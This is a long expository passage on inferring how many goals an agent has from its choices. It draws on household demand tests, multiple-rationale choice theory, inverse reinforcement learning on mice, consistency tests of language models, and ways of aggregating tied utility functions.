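Wine purchases respond to the price of milk by 9, but milk purchases respond to the price of wine by only 4, so the couple fails the test for a single shopper. In the power shifts that cause this failure, the row for wine is 2, 4, −6 and the rows for milk and bread are both −1, −2, 3. Every row is a multiple of 1, 2, −3, so the matrix has *rank one*. This happens because any effect that prices have on purchases through the balance of power must pass through the single number μ.

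This restriction is strong when the household buys many goods, but it can be tested only with five or more. With three or four goods, a rank-one term can account for any asymmetry. A household of k people has k − 1 relative weights, so the extra term has a rank of at most k − 1.

### Canadian singles and couples

Browning and Chiappori applied the test to a series of Canadian household spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. For couples, they also tested the weaker condition, a symmetric matrix plus a rank-one term, and did not reject it.

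Household data often violate symmetry, and researchers usually suspect a fault in the data or in the equations they fit to them. Such a fault should also affect the results for people living alone. But symmetry held for them and failed for couples, which suggests that the second person made the difference, although people who live alone also differ from couples in other ways.

Browning and Chiappori also tested *income pooling*, the prediction that a household's purchases depend on its total income and not on who earned it. This should hold if a couple has one fixed utility function, but the prediction failed for couples too.

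These tests were possible because households' circumstances varied. Estimating the Slutsky matrix requires differences in prices and total spending, and the pooling test requires differences in who brings in the money. Economists call who brings in the money a *distribution factor*, meaning a variable that changes the partners' influence without changing what they want or what they can afford together. Browning and colleagues give divorce laws and the ratio of men to women in the population as other examples.

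If prices don't vary, the only remaining test of whether a couple is efficient needs at least two distribution factors. Suppose a change in the divorce law raises spending on children's clothes by 20 dollars and lowers spending on restaurants by 10, while a change in one partner's share of the income raises spending on clothes by 10. If the couple is efficient, the change in income share must also lower spending on restaurants by 5 dollars, because both changes act through the same weight. With only one distribution factor, Browning and colleagues explain, no data can contradict efficiency unless economists assume more about what the partners want.

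### What else produces the same pattern

Failing to reject a condition does not confirm it, because surveys record a limited number of purchases, with errors, and researchers have to combine households that may want different things. The first concern in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) is that nobody can judge the Canadian result without knowing what couples would do if they were not efficient. If such couples also produced a rank-one term, the test could not distinguish couples who cooperate from couples who don't.

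They therefore studied partners who each spend their own income as they like, taking the other's spending as given. Both partners care about some goods, such as heating, whoever pays for them. These couples break symmetry too. *Non cooperative household demand* (Lechene and Preston, 2010) later proved that, in the general case, the extra term typically has a rank one higher than the number of shared goods. The rank is at most two if each partner's choices among the goods they pay for don't depend on the shared goods that the other provides.

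A rank of one favours cooperation, with an exception. In the earlier paper, Lechene and Preston found that uncooperative partners can also produce a rank-one term if they want the same things, both contribute to every shared good, and their preferences among shared goods don't depend on their private purchases. The income-pooling test on the Canadian data counts against this exception. Partners who both contribute to every shared good should pool their incomes, because each makes up for what the other doesn't pay, and the Canadian couples did not. The test doesn't count against the possibility that partners each paid for separate things.

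A more basic rival explanation has only one decision maker. A husband might do all the shopping and buy more of what his wife likes when she earns a larger share of their income. She needn't ask for anything or even know what he buys. At any moment he maximises one utility function, but the function contains a number that changes with their circumstances. If that number replaces μ, the algebra is the same, including the rank-one term.

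Browning and colleagues report a theorem by Chiappori and Ekeland about when a pattern of demand could come from a two-person household. The theorem covers smooth patterns that use up the budget and stay the same when all prices and incomes double. It also uses the Slutsky matrix, which describes how demand responds to prices when income is adjusted to compensate. If that matrix is the sum of a symmetric, negative semidefinite matrix and a rank-one term, some two-person household would produce exactly the same pattern, at least over a small range of prices and incomes. The data need not come from such a household, so a person living alone whose tastes shifted with prices could pass the test for a couple.

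Surveys usually record men's and women's clothing separately, which gives limited evidence of how a household divides its spending. If all goods are private and each partner cares only about their own consumption, these records are generally enough to work out how a change in income or in a distribution factor affects each partner's share of the money. They can't show that the household has two decision makers, because the calculation assumes that it does.

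An experimenter could run a version of the household tests on the gathering robot, with the time it takes to collect an apple standing in for its price and the length of the day for the budget. Light and temperature could serve as distribution factors, provided that neither made apples or water harder to reach. Suppose darkness makes the robot bring home 10 fewer apples and 20 more litres of water, and cold makes it bring home 4 fewer apples. If both act only through the balance between an apple member and a water member, cold should also make it bring home 8 more litres. An increase of only 1 litre would rule out that coalition. An increase of 8 would fit it, but would fit equally well a robot with one module and a single setting, controlled by light and temperature, for how many litres an apple is worth.

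## How many goals the evidence supports

Suppose the gathering robot usually goes for apples but sometimes leaves them behind. It may want only apples and make mistakes, or it may also want something else. An observer can explain any record of choices with a single goal by assuming enough mistakes, or without any mistakes by assuming enough goals. A near tie between explanations doesn't show how many goals or mistakes to assume.

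### One goal with mistakes, or many goals without

In a method from economics that Houtman and Maks published in 1985, the observer finds the single ranking of options that explains the most choices and treats the rest as errors. Liang (2016) points out in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* that this method can give the same score to a person with one preference who often makes errors and to a person who follows two preferences perfectly. Their future choices will differ, though, because only exceptions that come from a second preference will keep following the same pattern.

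Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, allow no mistakes. They look for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option on at least one of them. Their first example is a diner who picks chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but picks steak when the menu also offers frog's legs. No single ranking fits both choices, because adding frog's legs to the menu wouldn't change whether steak ranks above chicken. Two rankings are enough, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner could sensibly use both, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook steak well.

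This count differs from the order dimension of the pizza agent's preferences, because each choice has to follow only one of the rankings, and the rankings don't have to agree. With N options, the count never exceeds N − 1, because that many rankings can explain any choices. Suppose a diner doesn't choose lamb when all ten dishes are on the menu. Nine rankings are then enough, each with a different one of the other dishes first and lamb second. If the diner picks one of those nine dishes, the ranking that starts with it explains the choice. The diner picks lamb only when another dish is missing from the menu, and lamb is then the best remaining option in the ranking that starts with the missing dish.

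Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options grows, almost all possible patterns of choice need N − 1 rankings. A pattern of choice among 100 options that two rankings can explain is therefore unusual, but an observer who needs 99 rankings to explain one has learned nothing from them.

Some behaviour that seems to involve two goals needs only one ranking. Suppose the robot takes the option with the most apples if that option has at least ten, and otherwise takes the one with the most water. A single ranking can produce this behaviour by putting all the options with ten or more apples first, in order of apples, and the rest below, in order of water. Now suppose the robot takes the option with the most apples only if that option also has at least 3 litres of water. Offered 10 apples with 5 litres or 2 apples with 8 litres, it takes the 10 apples. If someone adds a third option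 of 12 apples with 1 litre, that option has the most apples but too little water, so the robot takes the 2 apples with 8 litres. No single ranking explains both choices, because the 10 apples with 5 litres are still available, so this robot needs two rankings.

The count can also be far too high. Someone who always orders their second-favourite wine follows a simple rule, but Kalai and colleagues prove that explaining it takes log₂ N rankings, or four for a list of 16 wines. An arbitrary ranking of 16 wines takes about 44 bits to specify, so one ranking plus the instruction "take the second" might take 50. Four rankings take 177, not counting the explanation of when each applies. When the field is very large, explaining a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale takes nearly as many rankings as there are candidates, though Kalai and colleagues suggest that two opposed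 preferences in balance may explain this voter better. They call their own approach crude for a related reason. The frog's-legs diner's two rankings are convincing partly because it is so easy to say when each applies.

In another family of models, the goals combine in every choice. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that even a researcher who knows exactly how a person's several selves combine their preferences typically can't test the model unless the number of selves is limited. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models*, shows that if the rule for combining utilities doesn't depend on their scale, at most five "reasons" are generally enough to account for each "mistake". Describing those reasons can take many more bits than listing the mistake as an exception. Identifying one exception among 1,000 choices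 takes about ten bits, whereas five utility functions of 30 bits each take 150.

### The same tie with three different answers

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An observer records 1,000 choices between two options. The utility function "apples" takes 30 bits and "water" takes 31, and each correctly predicts 800 of the choices. Encoding a record with 200 misses in 1,000 takes about 722 bits, so the totals are 752 bits for apples and 753 for water. (These figures leave out the few bits needed to state the error rates.)

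Whether it is worth using both functions depends on where the misses fall.

| How the two functions compare | Apples alone | Both functions |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on every choice | 752 | 783 |
| They disagree on 400 choices, each is right on half of these, and nothing predicts which | 752 | 461 |
| They disagree on the same 400 choices, and a 15-bit rule predicts which is right | 752 | 76 |

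In the first row, both functions mispredict the same 200 choices, so adding the water function uses 31 bits without correcting any of the apple function's errors. In the second row, both functions correctly predict the 600 choices on which they agree, so those choices need no extra bits. The other 400 take one bit each, like coin tosses, and the two functions take 61 bits. In the third row, a rule such as "apples by day, water by night" replaces those 400 bits.

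So the one-bit gap between the totals, 752 and 753, is compatible with a robot that has one goal and makes mistakes, a robot that has no preference between apples and water, and a robot whose goal changes with the light. To tell these robots apart, the observer has to compare the two functions choice by choice.

Using both functions shortens the description only if they disagree often enough. If they disagree on only 80 choices, again split evenly, using both takes 754 bits, slightly more than apples alone. If they disagree on 100, it takes 746, slightly less. A rule for switching between them doesn't have to be perfect. One that picked the right function in 90% of the 400 disagreements would bring the total to 264 bits. But the rule has to be short, because a list of which function applied in each disagreement would take 400 bits, exactly as many as it saved.

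Before accepting two goals, the observer should also try combining them into one. The weighted sum of apples and water from the earlier example takes 67 bits. If it predicted all 1,000 choices, it would be a better explanation than even the pair with the 15-bit rule, and the robot would have one goal.

Even the last row of the table can be described with one goal. "Apples by day, water by night" is a single utility function, of about 76 bits, if utility may depend on the time of day. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the diner, whose choices fit one ranking if "steak from a good kitchen" and "steak from an unknown kitchen" count as different dishes. The pattern is real and saves more than 600 bits whether we call it two goals or one complicated goal, and that choice is partly a matter of wording.

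### A price for each extra preference

Liang's method lies between the two extremes. If εₖ is the number of choices that even the best set of k rankings can't explain, the observer picks the k that minimises

$$k + \lambda\,\varepsilon_k$$

where λ sets how much an unexplained choice counts compared with an extra ranking. A new ranking is worth adding only if it explains at least 1/λ choices that would otherwise be errors. A very small λ gives Houtman and Maks's answer, and a λ above 1 gives Kalai and colleagues'.

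Liang tries this on a version of the frog's-legs diner with ten main dishes, where diners reverse their ranking when frog's legs are on the menu and occasionally make mistakes. One ranking explains 47% of the choices and two explain 93%. A third explains only another 3%, and it takes six to explain every choice. The observer should look for a sharp drop in how much each new ranking adds, which here comes after the second.

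If the observer makes n observations and sets the threshold 1/λ to some fraction p̃ of n, the method finds the true number of preferences K with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows, provided that

$$p \;\le\; \tilde p \;\le\; d\,(1-p)^K$$

Here p is the highest probability of an error, and d measures how often the preferences visibly conflict. To calculate d, divide the number of separate groups of K mutually conflicting choices by the total number of choices. With two preferences, an error rate of 5% and a d of 0.3, any threshold between 5% and 27% of the observations will work. This range shrinks as errors become more common or conflicts rarer, until no threshold is sure to work. With five preferences, Liang's guarantee fails once the error rate is much above 10%.

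Liang applied the method to data on 500 Danish households buying six kinds of milk. Crawford and Pendakur, who first analysed the data, had found that five preferences were enough to explain every household's purchases. The table shows how many households' purchases remain unexplained with fewer preferences, and the error rates at which Liang's method would choose each number.

| Number of preferences | Households unexplained | Assumed error rate |
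|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | above 20% |
| 2 | 79 | 10.6% to 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 3.6% to 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | below 1.6% |

An analyst who expects errors in 5% of cases would find three preferences. Liang thinks the fourth and fifth are better understood as errors, because keeping them means believing that almost no household's record contains an error. This seems right to me, but the table also shows how much the number of preferences depends on the assumed error rate. An analyst who expected errors in 15% of cases would find two preferences in the same data.

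The method has a weakness when every choice is between two options, as in the 1,000-choice example. A ranking and its reverse together explain every such choice, because one of them always favours whatever the robot took. Suppose the robot wants only apples and errs 20% of the time, but the observer assumes an error rate of 5%. Each ranking then has to explain 50 choices, and "fewest apples" explains 200, so the observer would conclude that the robot has two opposite goals. Description length avoids this mistake because it also counts the bits needed to record which goal applies to each choice. "Most apples" and "fewest apples" together take 62 bits, and recording which one applies each time takes 722 bits, the same as recording the errors. The total is 784 bits, which is worse than 752 for apples alone.

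Larger menus also help. If the robot sometimes mistakenly picks one of two inferior options at random, a second ranking can explain only about half of those mistakes.

Knowing the number of preferences doesn't reveal what they are. Suppose one ranking puts apples above pears above plums, and another puts pears above apples above plums. If apples move to the bottom of the second ranking, the pair can still explain every choice it could before, because the first ranking already covers every choice of apples. Liang proves that choices alone can never identify a set of three or more rankings, and can identify a pair only if each ranking's favourite is the other's least favourite. If the observer also records the context of each choice, such as whether it was day or night, enough data can reveal the rankings.

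### How hard it is to find the smallest number

The milk figures are approximate because finding the smallest number of preference rankings that fits a set of choices is computationally hard. It is easy to check whether a single ranking explains all the choices. But Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, proved that finding the fewest rankings is *NP-complete* when the choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus. Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but all known methods for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

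Their proof represents each choice as a dot and joins two dots if a single ranking could explain both choices. The observer's task is then to sort the dots into as few groups as possible, with every pair in a group joined. Computer scientists already knew that this problem was NP-complete. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, later showed that even deciding whether two rankings are enough is NP-complete.

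Apesteguia and Ballester found that the task is probably easier if the observer has seen a single choice from every possible menu. The running time then grows much more slowly with the amount of data. But even 15 options make more than 32,000 menus, so few observers will have such a record.

In a near tie, this means that "five goals explain the behaviour" often gives only an upper limit, because a better search might find an explanation with four. This matters less when the candidate goals are few and already known, as with apples and water, because the observer only has to compare them.

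### Mice in a labyrinth

Neuroscientists have had to decide how many goals to attribute to real animals. In an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues, mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 junctions and end points. Ten of the mice were thirsty and could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Researchers have since built at least four models of what these ten mice wanted, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring rewards from behaviour.

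In *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), Ashwood, Jha and Pillow modeled a mouse's reward as a sum of "goal maps", each of which gives a value to every place in the maze, with weights that change gradually during a trip. They fitted the model to 160 trips and tested its predictions on another 40. Using more than two maps did little to improve the predictions. One of the two maps had a high value at the water, and the other had a high value at the entrance, or "home". A third map repeated the water map. Water mattered most at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds.

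*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the mice switch abruptly from one goal to another. The model's predictions kept improving as the researchers added goals, up to four, the most they tried. They chose two, "thirsty" and "tired", because two gave the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each adjustable parameter.

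In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of switching goals depend on where the mouse was, and the reward depend on where it had just been. They tried two to five goals and found that three (water, home and exploring) fitted best. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) used a small neural network that summarises everything the mouse has done so far. With three goals, their model predicted moves in new data better than Ke and colleagues' model, with an average log-likelihood of −0.65 compared with −0.73. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52% and 48%, respectively.

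| Model | Goals | Why the researchers chose that number |
|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 2 | Predictions levelled off |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 | Lowest BIC |
| Ke and colleagues | 3 | Best fit of those tried |
| Sheng and colleagues | 3 | The task has two obvious goals, exploring makes a third, and predictions levelled off from four |

The studies differ on the number of goals partly because they used different data. Ashwood and colleagues used a clustering program to select similar trips, which also removed roughly the first 25 trips of each mouse. Ke and colleagues note that the earlier models used stereotyped trips of about 20 steps, while theirs used stretches of 500. A mouse probably explores more in the longer stretches, which leaves more behavior for a third goal to explain.

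The tests also differ in how strongly they penalise an unnecessary goal. Testing predictions on new data penalises a goal that fits only noise in the old data, but barely penalises a redundant one. When Ashwood and colleagues simulated an agent with exactly two goal maps, models with two and three maps predicted its behaviour equally well. Prediction scores therefore tend to level off rather than fall as goals are added, so researchers have to judge how many goals to include.

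BIC does penalize redundant goals, but the size of the penalty depends on how the model represents a goal. Each adjustable number adds roughly half the base-2 logarithm of the number of observations, or about six bits for the roughly 4,000 decisions that Ashwood and colleagues used. A goal map has 127 adjustable numbers, so it would add about 760 bits and would have to improve the fit by an average of 0.19 bits per decision to be worth including. Specifying a goal as a single place in the maze takes seven bits. A method that can describe goals in fewer bits will therefore find more of them in the same behaviour.

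Zhu and colleagues ran into this problem in another experiment, in which nine mice chose between two water spouts and the rewarded spout changed from time to time. Either two or three goals was acceptable under BIC, and the researchers chose three because that made more biological sense. The mice picked the correct spout 86% of the time in the state labelled "exploitation", 64% when "disengaged" and 56% during "exploration". Zhu and colleagues defend choosing the number of goals by hand because it lets researchers decide how finely to divide an animal's intentions. This is close to the view that nothing determines which candidate is right, at least for the number of goals.

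A separate reward function also needn't be a separate goal. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of people steering a robot arm, and it divided the movements into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. Someone who wants to put a cup on a shelf does the first three in turn, all for the same goal. The mice may also have had one goal throughout. Because the port gave water only every 90 seconds, a mouse that wanted only water would still have had a reason to leave after drinking. Sheng and colleagues also penalised rapid switching in the maze study, so the long, unbroken periods devoted to one goal come partly from the method.

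Better evidence for several goals would come from data that the researchers didn't use to infer them. Ke and colleagues could make such a check with a second set of recordings, of mice wandering in an empty arena. They treated each mouse's behaviour as a sequence of movements such as sniffing and grooming, and their model inferred five reward functions, one for each mode of behaviour, from 159 sequences. During two of the five modes, the inferred reward correlated fairly well with measured dopamine, at 0.40 and 0.48. Modes that reward pausing also became more common as the mice slowed down over time, as earlier research would suggest.

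But dopamine may also fit a model with a single reward. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes spontaneous mouse behaviour with one reward function whose value varies at random. The average of this reward matched dopamine better than fixed rewards did, especially when the random variation was skewed, as dopamine signals are. To decide between one variable reward and five that take turns, researchers would need to test both models on the same new sequences and penalise each model for its length.

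### One utility function and noise in language models

Researchers have also asked whether a single utility function fits language models' choices, allowing for some noise. Andrews (2026) reviews the evidence in *Revealed Rationality*. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfy the conditions for maximising expected utility, although some of their apparent goals were unappealing. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of such conditions, but far fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

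One common test checks whether a model's choices under a budget are consistent. Suppose a model has 10 dollars, apples cost 1 dollar and pears cost 2. It buys 2 apples and 4 pears, although 4 apples and 2 pears would have cost only 8 dollars. The prices then swap, and it buys 4 apples and 2 pears, although its earlier basket would now have cost only 8 dollars. Each purchase implies that the model prefers the basket it bought to the other one, so no sensible utility function fits both. The consistency score is the share of the budget that would have bought the rejected basket, here 0.8. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1.

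Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budgets of this kind in four areas, including food and risk. Its average scores were above 0.997, which indicates very little noise and is higher than people scored in comparable experiments. However, each test involved only two goods and fairly few budgets, and Andrews expects richer tests to be harder to pass.

A perfect score wouldn't identify the model's utility function, because the theorem behind the test guarantees only that at least one function fits, and usually many do. When choices are noisy and involve risk, an observer might estimate quite precisely how consistently a model chooses and still learn little about its goals. A model that rejects a bet may assign a low probability to winning or a low value to the prize.

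Andrews proposes using such scores to train models as well as to test them, by penalizing inconsistent choices. Nobody would need to supply correct answers, but the penalty would be the same whether the inconsistency came from random error or from two goals that apply in different situations. In the 1,000-choice example, the robot that switches goals at nightfall would be penalized just like one that makes random errors.

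Andrews partly avoids this by recommending that developers test consistency within one role at a time, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should match across roles. A role is a good candidate for the short rule that brought the total down to 76 bits. If a model's choices were consistent within each role but differed between roles, a few utility functions and a list of roles would describe them better than one utility function and a lot of noise. The evidence so far doesn't fit this pattern neatly, since Wen (2025), whose results Andrews also reports, found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices substantially less consistent.

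## What follows for acting on tied goals

A helper who wants to serve the gathering robot has to act even if apples and water still score 150 and 149. What the helper should do depends on why the goals tie.

Suppose the robot has only three options. X fills its store with apples, Y fills it with water, and Z brings a little of each. U₁ is the utility function for apples, and U₂ is the one for water. A one-bit lead for U₁ makes the odds 2 to 1 in its favor.

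| Option | U₁ | U₂ | Average at 2 to 1 odds | U₁ × U₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

If the robot has one goal and the helper doesn't know which, the helper should average the utilities by probability. X is then the best choice, despite a one-in-three chance that it does the robot no good. Z is never the best choice, because X and Y both average 5 at even odds, and at any other odds one of them averages more. Learning the goal before acting is worth up to 3.3 points, because a helper who knew it could always deliver 10.

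If the robot contains an apple module and a water module, both goals are real, and the odds don't show how much weight each module should get. The apple function leads because its description is one bit shorter, which is no reason to give the apple module twice the weight. Bargaining suits this case better. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they can't agree. If both would get zero, that option is Z. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) describes adding up utilities as the most commonly accepted way to settle such conflicts, and the Nash product as an important alternative that researchers often ignore.

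If the robot doesn't rank apples against water, the helper should change things only when doing so lowers none of the robot's utility functions. A robot that already has X keeps it, since either alternative would lower U₁. But a robot that started with Y or Z would keep that too, so this rule mostly preserves whatever the robot already has.

If no fact makes one of the goals the robot's real goal, the helper has no hidden answer to look for, and the robot need not contain modules that should be treated fairly. The helper can still average over the goals, but each weight then measures how well a goal describes the robot, not the probability that it is the real one.

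### Lotteries and repeated choices

A coin toss between X and Y is worth 5 on each function, which is more than Z is worth on either. If the helper can use lotteries, the Nash bargain therefore changes from Z to the coin toss, with a product of 25. Under unanimity, a robot with Z would switch to the coin toss, but a robot with X would still keep X. Averaging still favors X, because a lottery can't average more than the best option in it.

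The coin toss is better for both goals only before the result is known. If it lands on X, the water module gets nothing and would do better with Z. As with John and David's randomised contract, the gain depends on both sides accepting the result.

A helper who faces the same choice many times can alternate between X and Y instead of flipping a coin. Each goal still gets an average of 5. If a robot seeks apples by day and water by night, the helper could choose X by day and Y by night, so that each module's goal is served while that module is in control.

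### Proposals for combining inferred goals

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, averages utility functions without assuming that any of them is the real one. The proposal concerns a world made of cells that change according to a fixed rule, like the grid in Dennett's chess example. Any pattern of cells might be an agent. For a pattern s and a history of the world h, Bayes's rule gives each utility function u a probability, and the pattern's welfare W is the weighted sum:

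$$P(u\mid s)=\frac{P(s\mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)},\qquad W_s(h)=\sum_u P(u\mid s)\,u(h)$$

P(u) is higher for simpler functions, and P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent trying to maximise u would choose the pattern s. If a pattern serves no particular goal, most of the probability should go to constant functions, which never affect a decision. If apples and water are the gathering robot's only candidate goals, its welfare is two-thirds of U₁ plus one-third of U₂, and the helper picks X.

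Oesterheld calls W an expected utility but denies that there is an actual utility behind it, because only the pattern exists. Averaging can therefore make sense whether or not anything makes one of the goals the right one. Oesterheld also mentions that a pattern could instead have several utility functions at once, as a patient can have several diseases. Apples and water might then each get a probability of 90%, so evidence for one goal wouldn't have to count against the other.

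Kosoy's suggestion that an AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily works best when pursuing the wrong goal would lose almost nothing, as in her first uniqueness conjecture. It works badly for X and Y, since a helper who wrongly pursues water loses all 10 points. She also suggested a risk-averse method. One such method is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is Z, so a cautious helper who believes in a single goal may act just like one settling a bargain.

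PreDCA, Kosoy's proposal for an AI that assists humans, also has to combine goals across hypotheses about the universe, since different hypotheses may imply different human utility functions. She suggests either putting the functions on a common scale and combining them, or holding a vote in which each hypothesis is weighted by its prior probability. The vote would choose a *maximal lottery*, a lottery over options that no other lottery beats by weighted majority.

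If U₁ and U₂ were the only voters in the three-option example, U₁ would have two-thirds of the votes and X would win outright, even if Z were worth 9.9 on both functions, because the vote counts only which option each voter prefers. At exactly even odds, all the options would tie and the vote would not help choose between them. Lotteries become useful with three or more voters. If three equally weighted goals rank the options XYZ, YZX and ZXY, each option loses to another by two votes to one, and the maximal lottery gives each a one-third chance.

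Stuart Armstrong, Mindermann's co-author, has proposed building one utility function from a person's many *partial preferences*. A partial preference is part of the person's own mental model of the world, and it compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. Armstrong uses this mental model because he doesn't think behaviour alone can reveal preferences. His method extends the partial preferences to new situations, weights them and adds them up. Preferences about preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, can change the weights. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, the method works from the highest level of preferences down and updates its procedure after each level.

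He wants a single utility function partly because it seems more likely to stay the same when an agent modifies itself. He also expects the weighted sum to produce compromises. That is plausible for his example of an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive games online. But it fails in the three-option example, where no weights make Z the best option. A weighted sum favors a compromise only if the compromise is better than some lottery between the extremes.

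### No common scale

The averages above assume that a point of U₁ is worth as much as a point of U₂. The robot's behaviour doesn't support this or any other exchange rate, because rescaling U₁ or U₂ doesn't change any preference. If we triple U₂, the averages become 6.7 for X, 10 for Y and 6.7 for Z, and the helper should pick Y. Any factor above two reverses the original choice, so doubling U₂ is enough to cancel a one-bit lead.

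The problem doesn't arise when a weighted sum explains how the robot divides its effort, because the helper can infer the exchange rate between apples and water from the robot's choices. When apples and water are always in the same place, or the robot has no ranking between them, the helper has to get the rate from another source.

Oesterheld acknowledges the problem of scale but leaves it open. A preference for short descriptions doesn't solve it. Suppose "a trillion times the apples" takes 20 more bits to describe than "apples". The longer description is about a million times less probable, but its values are a trillion times larger, so it contributes about a million times as much to the sum. Oesterheld notes that restricting utilities to an interval such as 0 to 1 would avoid infinite values and allow the utilities to be normalised.

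The most familiar fix gives each function's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Its origins are unclear, though according to *Fair Utilitarianism*, the economist Kenneth Arrow credited the idea to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. One fault is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose the helper could also push the robot off a cliff, which is worth −30 on U₁ and 0 on U₂. U₁ now runs from −30 to 10, so after rescaling it gives 1 to X, 0.75 to Y and 0.85 to Z. The averages become 0.67 for X, 0.83 for Y and 0.70 for Z, so the helper switches from apples to water.

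The result can also depend on how much the helper can do. Suppose utility grows with the square root of the number of apples but in direct proportion to the amount of water. If the most anyone could supply is 100 apples and 100 litres, both amounts are worth 1 after rescaling. If a more capable helper could supply a million of each, 100 apples are worth 0.01 and 100 litres are worth 0.0001.

The online essay *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists several other ways to set the scale. To compare them, suppose the robot can visit one of ten sites. One has apples, six have water and three have nothing. One utility function assigns 1 to the site with apples, the other assigns 1 to each site with water, and both assign 0 to the rest. The table shows each kind of site's value after rescaling and weighting by the same 2 to 1 odds, with averages taken over the ten sites.

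| Quantity set to 1 for each function | Apples | Water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 0.67 | 0.33 | Apples |
| Best minus average | 0.74 | 0.83 | Water |
| Average minus worst | 6.67 | 0.56 | Apples |
| Variance | 2.22 | 0.68 | Apples |

"Best minus average" is how much an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would gain on average by learning it, since otherwise it could only choose at random. A random visit finds water 60% of the time, so learning that it wants water is worth only 0.4 to the robot, while learning that it wants apples is worth 0.9. Setting both to 1 therefore gives water more weight relative to apples. Each method has some appeal, but nothing in the robot's behaviour favours one over another. Methods that use an average or a variance also need a probability for each option, and listing an empty site twice would change their results.

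A related problem is that worst-case rules also depend on where each scale starts. Adding 5 to every value of U₂ doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it raises the worst case for X from 0 to 5, while the worst case for Z stays at 4. The cautious helper would then choose X.

The Nash bargain avoids both problems, provided that the disagreement point moves with the scale. But the helper has to decide what disagreement would mean, and that can determine the outcome. If a breakdown would cost the apple module 5 points and the water module nothing, the apple module's gain is 15 from X, 5 from Y and 9 from Z. The products are then 0, 50 and 36, so Y wins, and the apple module gets nothing because it had more to lose from a breakdown. If disagreement instead meant letting a randomly chosen module decide, each module's expected score would be 5, which is more than either gets from Z.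 Two people can often say what would happen if they walked away, but it is much less clear what disagreement would mean for two parts of a network that can't separate.

Voting and unanimity need no common scale or disagreement point. But voting ignores how much is at stake for each goal, and unanimity often yields no recommendation.

### Welfare when preferences are incomplete

In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015) study how to serve a group whose members can't rank some options. They give each member a set of utility functions instead of one, and they require the group to regard one option as at least as good as another whenever every member does. Under a technical condition, each of the group's utility functions must then be a weighted sum of one function from each member's set.

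They say a member might have a set of functions because the member is truly undecided, or because an observer has only partly identified the member's complete preferences. The same mathematics covers both cases, although they correspond to different readings of a near tie.

The theorem allows a group to have more complete preferences than its members. Suppose two robots share a store, and neither ranks apples against water. Their owner could satisfy the condition by ranking options only by their number of apples, because whenever both robots consider one option at least as good as another, that option has at least as many apples.

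In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) propose a condition that rules this out. If no member thinks that one option is at least as good as another, the planner mustn't think so either. Neither robot thinks that 10 apples are at least as good as 10 litres of water, or the reverse, so the owner has to leave the two unranked. Kurata and Nakamura prove that the planner must then keep a weighted sum for every combination of the members' utility functions, assuming that all the functions rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. If all the members have the same set of functions and the planner meets both conditions, the planner must have that set too.

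A helper who accepts this principle can't arbitrarily break a tie that comes from incomplete preferences. The principle is less persuasive when each robot has a definite preference that the owner hasn't discovered, since the robots haven't reserved judgment.

But leaving options unranked can make it impossible to criticise almost any outcome. Suppose the two robots have separate stores, and the owner has 10 apples and 10 litres of water to divide between them. Giving everything to one robot is Pareto-optimal, because any change would take something from that robot. So is every other way of handing out the whole supply. Mandler (2016), in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics*, argues that adding up utilities can solve this problem without deciding how much water an apple is worth. If each extra apple or litre matters less than the last, and the robots benefit equally, then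 giving each robot five apples and five litres produces the largest total, however the owner weights apples against water.

This solution still requires the owner to compare one robot's gains with the other's. Mandler says incomplete preferences make that comparison neither harder nor easier. The solution also doesn't help someone choosing between X and Y for a single robot, because that choice depends on the value of apples relative to water, which is missing.

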